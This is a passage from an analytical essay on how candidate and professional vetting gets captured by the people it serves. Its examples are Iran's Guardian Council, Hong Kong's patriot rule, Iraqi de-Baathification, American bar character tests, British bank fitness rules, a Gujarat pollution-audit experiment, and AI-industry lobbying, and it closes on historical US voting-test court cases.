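Hassan Rouhani's disqualification is even harder to explain as a judgment that he was unfit. He had spent eight years as president, sixteen as secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, and 24 in the Assembly of Experts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rouhani Warns of Undermining Presidential Powers in Iran*. In January 2024 the Guardian Council stopped him from standing for the Assembly again. AGSI, a Washington research institute, quotes an announcement that the Council's clerical members had made the decision, which means that Khamenei had directly appointed all the examiners.

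A fair examiner may change their mind when new evidence appears, so the reasons for a change matter. The Council does not usually publish them. Hossein Shariatmadari, a hardline newspaper editor, defended this as protecting candidates' dignity, according to MEMRI, an organisation that translates Middle Eastern media. He said the candidates themselves were told the reasons, but Rouhani said he had written three times without getting an answer. Privacy is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't justify withholding the reasons from a candidate who asks for them.

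He eventually received a confidential letter. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based in London, reported that the complaints in the letter included "lack of political insight" and insolence towards the judiciary and the Council. Examiners who treat criticism of themselves as a sign of bad character can easily fail almost any opponent.

The Council took a similar approach to Ali Larijani, a conservative who had been speaker of parliament for twelve years. Iran International's *Former Iran Speaker Barred From Presidential Race Challenges Decision* (2021) reported that the Council gave seven reasons for rejecting him six months after the election. A leaked letter cited his past political positions, his stance on the 2015 nuclear agreement and close relatives living in the United States and Britain, according to the news site IranWire. Relatives abroad could be a genuine security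 concern, since a foreign government might put pressure on them, but support for an agreement that Iran had signed is an ordinary political opinion.

Larijani's brother Sadegh sat on the Council at the time. He called its decisions "indefensible" and blamed security agencies for giving it false reports, as USIP recounts. Sadegh had a personal interest and was also a rival of the favourite, Ebrahim Raisi. But even Raisi, then head of the judiciary, whose office nominates half of the Council, said the field was too narrow. Raisi won easily, and turnout fell to 48%, from 73% four years earlier.

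In 2025 Larijani became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, the body that coordinates Iran's defence. The German broadcaster DW described him as the country's unofficial strongman. If he was too great a risk to run for president, it is odd that the state put him in charge of its security. The reason may well be that the leader can dismiss a secretary at will, while a president has a mandate from millions of voters. That would imply that the Guardian Council was worried more about his independence than about his loyalty to the state.

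### How far the leader controls the result

The supreme leader can change the Council's decisions informally. In 2005 the Council reinstated two reformist presidential candidates after the leader, Khamenei, told it to. In 2021 the Council rejected Masoud Pezeshkian, a reformist member of parliament, as a presidential candidate. In early 2024 it let him stand for parliament, and he said this was because the leader had spoken in his favor. A few months later it approved him to run for president, and he won.

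Pezeshkian's victory is the best evidence against a simple account of the loop. The Council let one reformist compete with five conservatives, and the voters chose him. Perhaps the rulers wanted to raise turnout or thought he would lose. Either way, controlling who could run did not give them complete control over the result. But Pezeshkian's chance to stand still depended heavily on people he was trying to defeat.

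The Council has been stricter when the opposition was winning. After conservatives did badly in the parliamentary election of 2000, it refused more than 3,600 reformists and independents at the next one. In the 2024 election for the Assembly of Experts, none of a reformist coalition's candidates passed, according to the Middle East Institute. The Council also refused Rouhani a place in that election, in which Alireza Arafi, one of the six clerics on the Council, was a candidate and came first in Tehran.

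That Assembly soon had to do its main job, choosing a Supreme Leader, after American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026. The constitution gives a Guardian Council cleric a seat on the interim leadership, and CGTN (2026) reported that officials selected Arafi. In March the Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba (Gambrell, Metz and colleagues, 2026, *Iran’s Assembly of Experts picks 56-year-old Mojtaba Khamenei as next Supreme Leader*). His father's appointees had approved everyone who voted on the succession, and Mojtaba now appoints the Council's clerics.

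In 2024 another Stimson Center article argued that Mojtaba benefited from the sidelining of Rouhani, the Larijani brothers and other established politicians. This does not prove that the Council planned the succession, and the war may have influenced the Assembly's choice. But an Assembly with more of Mojtaba's critics might have chosen someone else.

The war has not stopped the Council's work. In July it approved a law that lets parliament meet remotely in an emergency, according to The Levant Files' *Neither War Nor Peace* (2026). The authorities postponed local elections due on 1 May, and an official said in November that they would not take place before the Iranian year ends in March 2027. The judiciary chief, who nominates the Council's lawyers, also kept his job, Novak reported for an opposition website in *Ejei's Reappointment Signals the Regime's Commitment to Judicial Repression*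 (2026). The Council has yet to vet a national election under the new leader.

### Hong Kong's rule that only patriots may govern

In March 2021, China's legislature rewrote Hong Kong's election rules to ensure that only "patriots" would govern the city. The vote was 2,895 to none, with one abstention. The idea goes back to Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, who said in 1984 that patriots should form the core of Hong Kong's government. His definition was fairly broad. A patriot respected the Chinese nation, sincerely supported China's recovery of Hong Kong from Britain and did not want to harm the city's prosperity or stability. Deng added that a patriot might believe in capitalism, feudalism or even slavery.

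The government had a serious argument for a stricter rule. Violent clashes accompanied the 2019 protests, and some activists asked foreign governments to impose sanctions on Hong Kong. In 2020 opposition politicians held an unofficial primary as part of a plan to win a majority in the legislature, reject the budget and force the Chief Executive, the head of the city's government, to resign. Beijing saw this as an attempt to paralyse the state. The opposition pointed out that Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law, allowed legislators to reject a budget.

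Beijing also had a more immediate reason to change the system. Pro-democracy candidates won the November 2019 local elections by a landslide, with turnout of about 70%. The blogger biglychee, a critic of the government, argues in *HK holds election hardly anyone can vote in* (2026) that this result led directly to the new rules. The timing supports this claim, although the protests and the planned budget veto would probably have worried Beijing even if the opposition had done less well.

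Candidates now have to get through several stages:

1. A candidate for the Legislative Council needs nominations from all five sectors of the Election Committee, a body of 1,500 people whose members have been through vetting themselves.
2. The national security police check the candidate's past words and actions.
3. A security committee chaired by the Chief Executive advises on whether the candidate will uphold the Basic Law and bear allegiance to Hong Kong.
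4. A vetting committee, which the Chief Executive appoints and the second most senior official chairs, makes the decision. Nobody can challenge a decision based on the security committee's advice in court.

The law's examples of disloyal conduct include specific acts, such as advocating independence, but also indiscriminately opposing the government's proposals in order to stop it from functioning. A legislator who votes against nine out of ten government bills may be trying to sabotage the government or may just think the bills are bad, and the examiners have to infer the motive.

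Hong Kong's Election Committee chooses the Chief Executive, nominates every candidate for the legislature and elects 40 of the legislature's 90 members. In 2021 John Lee, then the city's second most senior official, chaired the new vetting committee when it approved candidates for the Election Committee. In May 2022 the Election Committee elected him Chief Executive with more than 99% of the vote; he was the only candidate. He then gained the power to appoint the vetting committee. Beijing has the final say over both the rules and the Chief Executive's appointment, so it can intervene if a local official uses these powers in a way it dislikes.

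### A test that almost nobody fails

In 2016 officials barred six candidates from the legislative election for supporting independence or similar causes. In 2020 they barred twelve, including four sitting legislators, and the government then postponed the vote. The vetting committee that took over in 2021 has hardly needed to refuse anyone.

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators elected by local districts | 35 of 70 | 20 of 90 | 20 of 90 |
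| Candidates refused | 6 | 1 of 154 | 0 of 161 |
| Turnout | 58.3% | 30.2% | 31.9% |
| Seats won outside the pro-Beijing camp | about 30 | 1 | 0 |

Hong Kong refused only one applicant in 2021, reportedly because he held a government job that disqualified him, not because of his patriotism. Most of the opposition had stopped applying, so the drop in refusals since 2016 doesn't show that vetting had become more lenient. Many opposition leaders were in prison or abroad, and others had given up on an election in which they needed nominations from their opponents. The courts later convicted 45 people over the 2020 primary.

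The Democratic Party's case helps show whether the test really concerned loyalty to China. Its founders had supported the city's return to Chinese rule, and the party did not advocate independence. It put up no candidates in 2021, so officials could truthfully say they hadn't refused any. In 2023 some of its members tried to enter the district elections, but couldn't get enough nominations from local committees filled with government appointees. If officials had sincerely applied Deng's definition, even a harsh test should have admitted people like them. It might also have admitted a few loud critics of the police or the government's housing policy, as earlier elections had.

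Members of the pro-Beijing camp argue about economic policy and local services, but nobody in the legislature represents the large share of voters who used to support the opposition. Many of those voters seem to have stopped voting. Turnout among people aged 30 and under was 7% in 2021, compared with 46% among those over 60, according to a newspaper report that the same blogger quotes in *A cunning solution to low voter turnout* (2026). Before the change, turnout had been above 50% in every age group.

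Outsiders now have less evidence to judge the system by. Cheng (2026), in *Concerns raised as Hong Kong stops compiling voter turnout data*, reported that the election authorities have stopped compiling turnout by age and sex because they see no operational need for it. Since 2021 it has also been a crime to urge people to boycott an election or spoil their ballots. The city's top court upheld this law in June 2026, judging it a proportionate way to protect elections from organised campaigns, according to Wong (2026) in *Hong Kong’s top court rejects challenge to law*. But the law makes it dangerous for opponents of the vetting to encourage the most obvious form of protest.

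The Election Committee held its own election in November 2026. Xinhua's *Hong Kong announces results of 2026 Election Committee subsector elections* (2026) reported that 856 candidates competed for 723 seats, so 84% of them won. Another 259 people took seats unopposed. According to Global Times' *Hong Kong Election Committee Subsector Ordinary Elections successfully held* (2026), 5,640 people voted, or 0.14% of the city's electorate by biglychee's figure.

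In Xinhua's *Central government spokesperson hails Hong Kong's 2026 Election Committee subsector elections* (2026), a Beijing spokesperson praised the diversity of the candidates, who included business people, grassroots workers and newcomers from the mainland, and said the contest was more competitive than the previous one. Both claims may be true. The vetting narrows the range of political views among the candidates, who can all support the government and still differ widely in occupation and origin.

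### De-Baathification in Iraq

The Baath Party ruled Iraq under Saddam Hussein until the American-led invasion of 2003. It had tortured and killed opponents on a huge scale, and many Iraqis feared that its members would sabotage a new government or try to regain power. On 16 May 2003 the occupation authority dismissed everyone in the party's top four ranks from public employment and banned them from returning. It also removed ordinary full members from the top three layers of management in ministries, hospitals, universities and other public bodies.

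Party rank was much easier to establish than belief, and a rule based on rank was closer to a conduct rule than Iran's standard of piety or Hong Kong's standard of patriotism. But rank was a crude guide to a person's intentions, because many teachers, doctors and engineers had joined the party to get a job or a promotion. Tens of thousands of people lost their posts. Mithal al-Alusi, who helped run the new de-Baathification commission in its first year, had himself belonged to the party until 1976.

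The occupation authority handed the work to Iraq's Governing Council, whose members it had chosen. Ahmed Chalabi, a former exile on the council, took charge of the commission. He had campaigned for years to overthrow Saddam and had good reason to take the danger seriously, but he also wanted to win elections.

Parliament reformed the system in January 2008, with only 140 of its 275 members present. The new law allowed many lower-ranking Baathists to get their jobs or pensions back. It also replaced the commission with an Accountability and Justice Commission, whose leaders needed parliament's approval. Parliament had not approved any by the time of the next election, so Chalabi and the commission's director, Ali al-Lami, carried on.

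In January 2010, two months before that election, the commission barred about 500 candidates. Chalabi and Lami were themselves candidates for a Shia-led alliance, and several of the people they barred belonged to competing alliances, especially the secular one led by Ayad Allawi, a former prime minister. The best known was Saleh al-Mutlaq, who had sat in parliament since the previous election. Defenders of the list pointed out that it included many Shia as well as Sunni candidates. This counts against a purely sectarian explanation, but the two alliances the list hurt most both drew support from Shia and Sunnis.

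Some of the people the commission barred had probably been senior Baathists, and a sincere commission could have discovered new evidence about hundreds of people. But it would also have had good reason to show that evidence to independent judges and to keep members who were candidates out of the decisions. Chalabi and Lami announced the bans without first doing either.

Judges on an appeals panel first proposed letting the barred candidates run and reviewing their cases after the vote. This would have kept weak accusations from depriving voters of candidates, though it could have left winners in doubt for months. After Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki and other politicians objected, the panel gave way and reviewed the appeals in a few days. It reinstated fewer than thirty people. Many parties had already replaced their barred candidates, which was quicker than fighting for them.

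Allawi's alliance still came first, with 91 seats to 89 for Maliki's. The commission then tried to disqualify several winners, and losing even a few seats might have dropped Allawi's alliance to second place. In May, the appeals panel let nine threatened winners, most of them from his alliance, keep their seats. Independent review, which had done little for candidates before the vote, did more for winners afterward. Maliki nevertheless stayed in power by forming a larger coalition.

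Parliament lifted the ban on Mutlaq that December as part of the deal to form a government, and he became deputy prime minister. Nobody had shown in the meantime that the accusations were false. His past had kept him out of the election, but it stopped being an obstacle once the other parties needed his support. As with Larijani in Iran, it is hard to believe that the gatekeepers and their allies had ever treated the danger as the main issue.

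By the election of November 2025, the youngest people who could have held high rank under Saddam were well into middle age. A rule against former senior Baathists should therefore have affected fewer candidates at each election. Yet election officials had excluded more than 800 candidates by early October. They excluded some under the de-Baathification law and others for criminal records. They also used a requirement of "good conduct", almost as vague as Louisiana's "good character and reputation", against people accused of insulting religious rituals or the armed forces. At least one sitting member of parliament, a critic of Iraq's militias, regained his place on appeal.

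An honest de-Baathification system should eventually finish its work, and several Central European countries set tighter limits than Iraq did on their vetting of former communists. Iraq's commission still exists more than two decades after the Baathist regime fell. In July 2026 the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria published a document naming Jabbar Hardan as the commission's new head.

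## How the certified come to control their own certification

In Iran, Hong Kong and Iraq, governments and their allies used examiners to keep rivals out. Tests for professions and industries more often go wrong by becoming lenient with established members while staying strict with newcomers. This is industry capture, and it can happen even if nobody dismisses an honest examiner or appoints a loyal one.

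### Why examiners side with the industry

A regulator usually knows less about the firms it regulates than they do. A bank knows which of its loans are bad, for example, and a factory knows what it releases at night. Officials who have to ask the firms how the business works tend to adopt the firms' view of which risks matter.

The regulator also needs staff who understand the business, and most such people have worked in the industry or may want to later. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them. But the prospect of an industry job can make officials stricter, since a firm facing tough rules will pay well for someone who knows them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in 2014 that American bank regulators left for private jobs more often when enforcement was strict, which fits this explanation better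 than the idea that officials favor future employers.

A firm's influence over its assessor also depends on how the assessor is paid. Each firm has little influence when a compulsory levy on the whole industry funds the assessor, but a client has a lot when it can hire a different auditor next year.

Finally, as Gibbons noted, the industry has much more reason than the public to pay close attention to the rules. If a rule costs 50 million customers $2 each a year and earns five companies $20 million each, each company could spend millions defending it and still profit. Stigler (1971) built his theory of regulation on this imbalance. According to ProMarket (2021), he took the idea that small groups organise more easily from the economist Mancur Olson. Producers can also reward helpful politicians with campaign money and, later, jobs.

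Established firms often want protection from newcomers most of all. American law required the Civil Aeronautics Board to license airlines that were "fit, willing, and able" to fly a route the public needed. Stigler observed that the Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. A fit newcomer could still be refused, because the Board also considered whether the public needed another airline, and the existing airlines could argue that it didn't.

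### When is a friendly rule captured?

Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it. Even according to an admiring reassessment in ProMarket, he overclaimed. Regulators sometimes impose rules that an industry hates, and a rule that an industry likes may also be good for everyone else.

Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), therefore ask for much more evidence. A critic has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry meant to cause the change and plausibly did. They also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation. Abolishing the regulator may be the remedy for strong capture, but in cases of weak capture it would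 remove protection that still works.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest, but even in that case the evidence is weaker than most people assume. Their standard will miss some real capture, since companies seldom record an intent to harm the public. But a looser standard would treat any rule that a company likes as corrupt.

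Rules can also protect established firms by accident. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. A large company can afford the high cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective more easily than a small inventor can. The American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their paperwork led many smaller banks to close or sell. A licence for AI developers could also favour established firms, even if nobody intended it to.

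### Character tests for American lawyers

American states require new lawyers to prove their good character, usually to a committee made up mostly of lawyers. Deborah Rhode, a legal scholar at Stanford, published the classic study of these tests, *Moral Character as a Professional Credential*, in 1985. She found that states refused about 0.2% of applicants on character grounds, and that 41% of jurisdictions refused nobody.

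Committees looked for crimes, dishonesty, unpaid debts and cheating at university, but the standard was loose enough to cover much else. Rhode listed women, minorities, adulterers, radicals and bankrupts among those the bar had excluded. States began to investigate character more seriously in the 1920s, when many children of Jewish and Catholic immigrants were entering the profession and its leaders openly worried about them. In Pennsylvania, which introduced character interviews in 1928, examiners rejected some applicants for seeming dull and others for seeming too shrewd.

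After the Second World War, bar committees shifted their attention to suspected communists. George Anastaplo, who had served as an air force navigator, applied to the Illinois bar in 1950. He told the committee that people have a right to overthrow an oppressive government, an idea he took from the Declaration of Independence. The committee then asked whether he was a Communist, though it had no evidence that he was. He refused on principle to answer. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his exclusion by five votes to four in 1961, and he never practised law.

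Examiners today worry less about applicants' politics and private lives, and many states have clearer standards. But Levin (2023), in *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)*, found that eleven states still had no published standards and that only seven jurisdictions had recently published any figures. Three of those seven reported how many people they had refused in a year, two in total. In the 1970s, a New York committee member had objected that publishing such figures would "ruin the mystique of the committee". Refusal figures also leave out people who never went to law school because they expected to be refused, and nobody knows how many there are.

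Applicants also face stricter standards than practising lawyers. A Maryland committee rejected one applicant partly for his offensive posts, which a committee member had found in chatrooms about martial arts videos. Levin points out that the same posts would not have disqualified a practising lawyer. Maryland's highest court also refused him, officially for another reason, which a dissenting judge called "a rather minor transgression".

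Abby Padlock applied to the Wisconsin bar with a conviction for possessing marijuana, after police caught her transporting 114 pounds of it. When a member of the board of bar examiners asked her directly about her past, she admitted an earlier drug deal that the police had never discovered, and the board counted this against her. The state's supreme court overruled the board in 2021, saying that expecting applicants to volunteer such things would put honest people at a disadvantage. Oliver Ellsworth had made a similar argument about England's sacramental test.

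All this might be worthwhile if the tests identified future bad lawyers, but in Connecticut they barely did. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2013) tracked people who joined the state's bar between 1989 and 1992 until 2009, and compared 145 lawyers who had been in trouble with the disciplinary authorities with 1,198 who had not. Overdue credit card debts raised the likelihood of discipline by 2.7%, about as much as being male (2.5%). A history of mental health problems raised it by 2.2%, and only for milder punishments. Nothing on the application form made much difference, and combining the answers did not produce a useful prediction either.

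The study covered only Connecticut, and disciplinary records miss lawyers whose clients never complain. It also couldn't follow the people the state turned away, but they were only about 0.14% of applicants. An earlier Minnesota study found some connection between applicants' conduct and later discipline, though Levin considers its design weak. Informal tracking in Michigan found no connection. Psychologists have better tests, built on traits such as conscientiousness, but even those predict misconduct at work only modestly.

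Lawyers gain from the character test even if it doesn't work. It helps persuade the public that lawyers are trustworthy, and it supports their claim to regulate themselves and do most legal work exclusively. It places almost no burden on established members, because they have already passed. These benefits don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, since many examiners sincerely want to protect clients. Rhode wanted to put more of the effort into disciplining practising lawyers, which would protect clients better but would burden the people who run the system.

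### Britain's "fit and proper" bankers

British law requires the people who run banks to be "fit and proper". Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) approved them based on their honesty, competence and personal finances. According to a 2009 review by its chairman, Adair Turner, the FSA had concentrated on honesty and assumed that a bank's board was better placed to judge whether a candidate had the skills for the job. This left much of the test to the banks that wanted their candidates approved.

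The industry also had a seat on the FSA's board. James Crosby joined the board in 2004 while he was chief executive of the bank HBOS, and later became the FSA's deputy chairman. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008. Crosby resigned from the FSA in February 2009, after HBOS's former head of regulatory risk told members of parliament that Crosby had dismissed him for warning about the bank's rapid growth. Crosby denied the allegation. Nobody showed that he had protected HBOS from the regulator, but the FSA had chosen a deputy chairman whose record it might have to investigate.

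After the crisis the FSA began to interview candidates for the most important jobs. It still approved Paul Flowers as chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. Flowers was a Methodist minister and former local politician who had worked in a bank only briefly, when he was young. The FSA knew this, and relied on experienced deputy chairmen to make up for it. In 2013 the bank revealed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. When a parliamentary committee asked Flowers how large the bank's assets were, he guessed £3 billion, but the correct figure was £47 billion.

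A newspaper then filmed Flowers arranging to buy illegal drugs, which got far more attention. His ignorance of banking matters more here, because an examiner could have discovered it with a few questions about a balance sheet. It's hard to call this capture, because there is no good evidence that the bank pressured the FSA into approving him. The FSA seems to have deferred to a respectable institution's choice of its own chairman.

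A parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the system was failing. Its replacement, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, began in March 2016. Regulators still approve the most senior managers in advance, but each now has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The system therefore depends less on an examiner's prediction about someone's character and more on what the person later does. The bank itself certifies each year that lower-level staff who could cause serious harm are fit and proper.

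Under the original, tougher law, a senior manager would have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps or be guilty of misconduct. Banks objected, and the Treasury dropped this requirement in 2015 before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove its case instead. The industry got what it wanted, but there was also a good argument that people shouldn't have to prove their innocence.

In a 2020 evaluation, the Bank of England's regulatory arm reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the firms were describing themselves to their own regulator, and there was no similar group of British banks outside the regime to compare them with. Clear responsibilities may have changed how managers work even if regulators seldom punish anyone.

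British regulators have punished few senior managers so far. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but let him keep his job. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The Financial Conduct Authority later banned Staley from senior jobs in finance over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. All three cases concerned specific conduct, for which the regulators had documents.

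In July 2025 the Treasury proposed halving the regime's overall burden and removing the annual certification rules from the statute so that regulators could write simpler ones. Some of the paperwork probably achieves little. But banks can count the cost of filling in forms much more easily than anyone can count the failures the forms prevented, so a review based on what firms report will tend to favour cuts.

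### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different design can reduce industry capture comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Each heavily polluting plant there had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the plant's emissions to the state regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and required them to hold technical degrees. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

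In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring the pollution properly would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years:

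- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the recheck earned more.

Near the end, the researchers also sent engineers to recheck some of the plants under the old system.

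| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Average fee, in rupees | about 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings reported at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings actually in that range, according to the recheck | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, mostly because they released cleaner wastewater. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

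Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to finding more honest auditors. A character test for auditors would have missed this, because the same firm's honesty depended on who hired and paid it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell exactly how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Paying auditors more without rechecking their work would probably have achieved little, because they could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants. The engineers who did the rechecking might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than two years. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth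 $7,300.

The same conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own assessors. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Dean Ball's plan for private AI certifiers would also let developers choose among them, though the threat of losing their licences for being lax would provide some of the discipline that rechecking provided in Gujarat. Rechecking works only if a second examiner can measure the same thing, as an engineer can by sampling the same chimney. Two interviewers who disagree about a chief executive's integrity have no comparable measurement to resolve their disagreement.

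### How AI companies influence their regulators

AI companies have every advantage that Stigler described. They know more about their models than any government does, employ many of the people who could examine them, and have far more at stake than an ordinary voter.

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten thought companies shaped academic research, for example by funding it, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. Most were more worried about weak or missing regulation than about rules that shut out competitors. The interviews are a good guide to where influence might occur, but they can't establish that it changed a particular law.

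Spending on lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying the US federal government in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent a similar amount in 2025, and Meta spent more than $26 million, though on many subjects besides AI.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards. An incumbent legislator can now expect AI money on either side. This makes it harder for one company to dictate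 policy, but it makes the industry more important to every candidate.

Industry lobbying against state AI laws has had mixed results. In 2025 several large technology companies and investors supported a ten-year ban on such laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to one. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave opponents of state regulation part of what Congress had refused. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, but only after securing changes that brought it closer to California's milder law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies had lobbied for a weaker law, but they could reasonably argue that similar rules in both states would be easier to follow, so this is at most a case of weak capture.

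In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by frightening people about AI. Anthropic had recently endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. A company might support such a law out of concern for safety or to burden smaller rivals. But the law's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would be a poor way to hinder start-ups. A licence that every new developer needed before training a model would deserve more suspicion.

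Sacks was a technology investor, and had received ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some of his investments. His colleague Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from the AI company Scale AI. Others have moved from government to AI companies. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He said he would give the money to charity, and the rules for former ministers barred him from lobbying the government for two years after he left office. Another former British minister, George Osborne, joined OpenAI soon afterwards.

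None of these moves proves that anyone did a company a favour, and a government that refused to hire from the industry would struggle to find people who understood the technology. Longer waiting periods before officials can join companies they have overseen would reduce the temptation, but would also put off some good applicants unless public salaries rose. Governments could more easily copy Gujarat's payment system by charging all frontier developers a levy and assigning the outside testers themselves. The testers would still depend on the developer for access to its models, so the law would have to guarantee a second team the same access as the first.

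## Why captured tests are hard to appeal or repeal

A captured test does more harm when the people it excludes can't easily get rid of it. Drivers who fail an unfair driving test can complain, sue, or vote for a government that promises a better one, but people who fail an unfair voting test can't vote for its repeal and lose influence over the politicians who choose the judges.

Mississippi wrote an understanding clause into its constitution in 1890, at a convention with one Black delegate out of 134. According to a motion described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. Mississippi*, the state had 190,000 Black voters and 69,000 white voters before then, so Black voters could have defeated the new constitution in a popular vote. The convention adopted it without holding one. Afterwards, Black Mississippians needed allies in the legislature to remove the clause, and the clause helped stop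 them from electing any.

### Gibbons's reply to the critics

Gibbons thinks critics of voter examinations overstate how easy capture is. He argues that even if one self-interested party wrote the examination alone and its rivals refused to cooperate, opponents could ask independent judges to strike down a rigged examination. American judges have sometimes done this with gerrymanders, which are electoral boundaries that politicians draw to favour one group.

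Opponents could also use the surveys that help a government choose its examination questions. From these they could guess the questions, then teach their supporters the answers or pay them to learn.

Gibbons concedes that both defences are limited. Judges may side with the government or refuse to decide, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in 2019 when it ruled that federal courts can't hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering. A government that loses in court can write a subtler examination. Preparation is expensive for the opposition, which has to teach many people something new, while the government can choose questions its supporters can already answer. Paying for this may also make the opposition dependent on rich donors. Gibbons concludes that capture is a serious problem, but less serious than the critics say.

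His argument is mostly about which questions a government would choose. It is weaker against the other method of capture, in which examiners treat the same answers differently.

### Courts that declined to help

In 1896, a lawyer for Henry Williams, a Black man charged with murder in Washington County, Mississippi, challenged the all-white grand jury that had indicted him. Jurors had to be qualified voters, so a biased voting test could also produce biased juries. The lawyer argued that the state constitution let officials register or reject whomever they liked. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Williams's appeal in 1898, and Mississippi hanged him the next year.

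Justice McKenna did consider how officials applied the law, though the ruling is sometimes summarised as a refusal to look beyond the law's text. He compared the case with one from 1886, in which San Francisco had refused about 200 Chinese applicants permission to run laundries in wooden buildings and granted nearly everyone else's requests. The Court had ruled then that applying a law so unequally was unconstitutional even if the law itself was fair. McKenna thought Williams had shown nothing comparable, "only that evil was possible".

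The examiners controlled most of the proof that a court could reasonably ask for. Oral tests left few records, whereas anyone could count San Francisco's decisions on permits. McKenna also gave almost no weight to the Mississippi supreme court's admission that the convention "swept the field of expedients" to obstruct Black voting.

Jackson Giles brought a much more specific complaint from Alabama. He had voted in Montgomery for thirty years before the state adopted a new constitution in 1901. Under its rules, veterans, their descendants and people of "good character" who understood the duties of citizenship could register for life until the end of 1902. After that, applicants would face stricter tests of literacy, employment or property. Giles said registrars had accepted all the white men who applied and refused him and many other qualified Black men because of their race. He asked the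 federal courts to put him and the others on the rolls.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Justice Holmes, writing for the majority over three dissents, accepted these claims for the sake of argument and still refused to help. He reasoned that if the whole registration scheme was a fraud, the Court could not add another voter to its "fraudulent lists". He also doubted that a court order would work, because if most white people in Alabama were determined to stop Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". He concluded that relief would have to come from the people of the state, or from Congress and the president.

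Holmes's first reason is weak, because the Court could have struck down the unfair tests and left the ordinary rules on age and residence in place. His second is more serious, because Congress had repealed most of its voting enforcement laws in 1894 and the Court had no officials of its own to supervise elections. But telling Giles to seek help from the people of Alabama was of little use, because the case was about who counted as the people, as the historian Eric Foner points out (Foner, in *The Court*).

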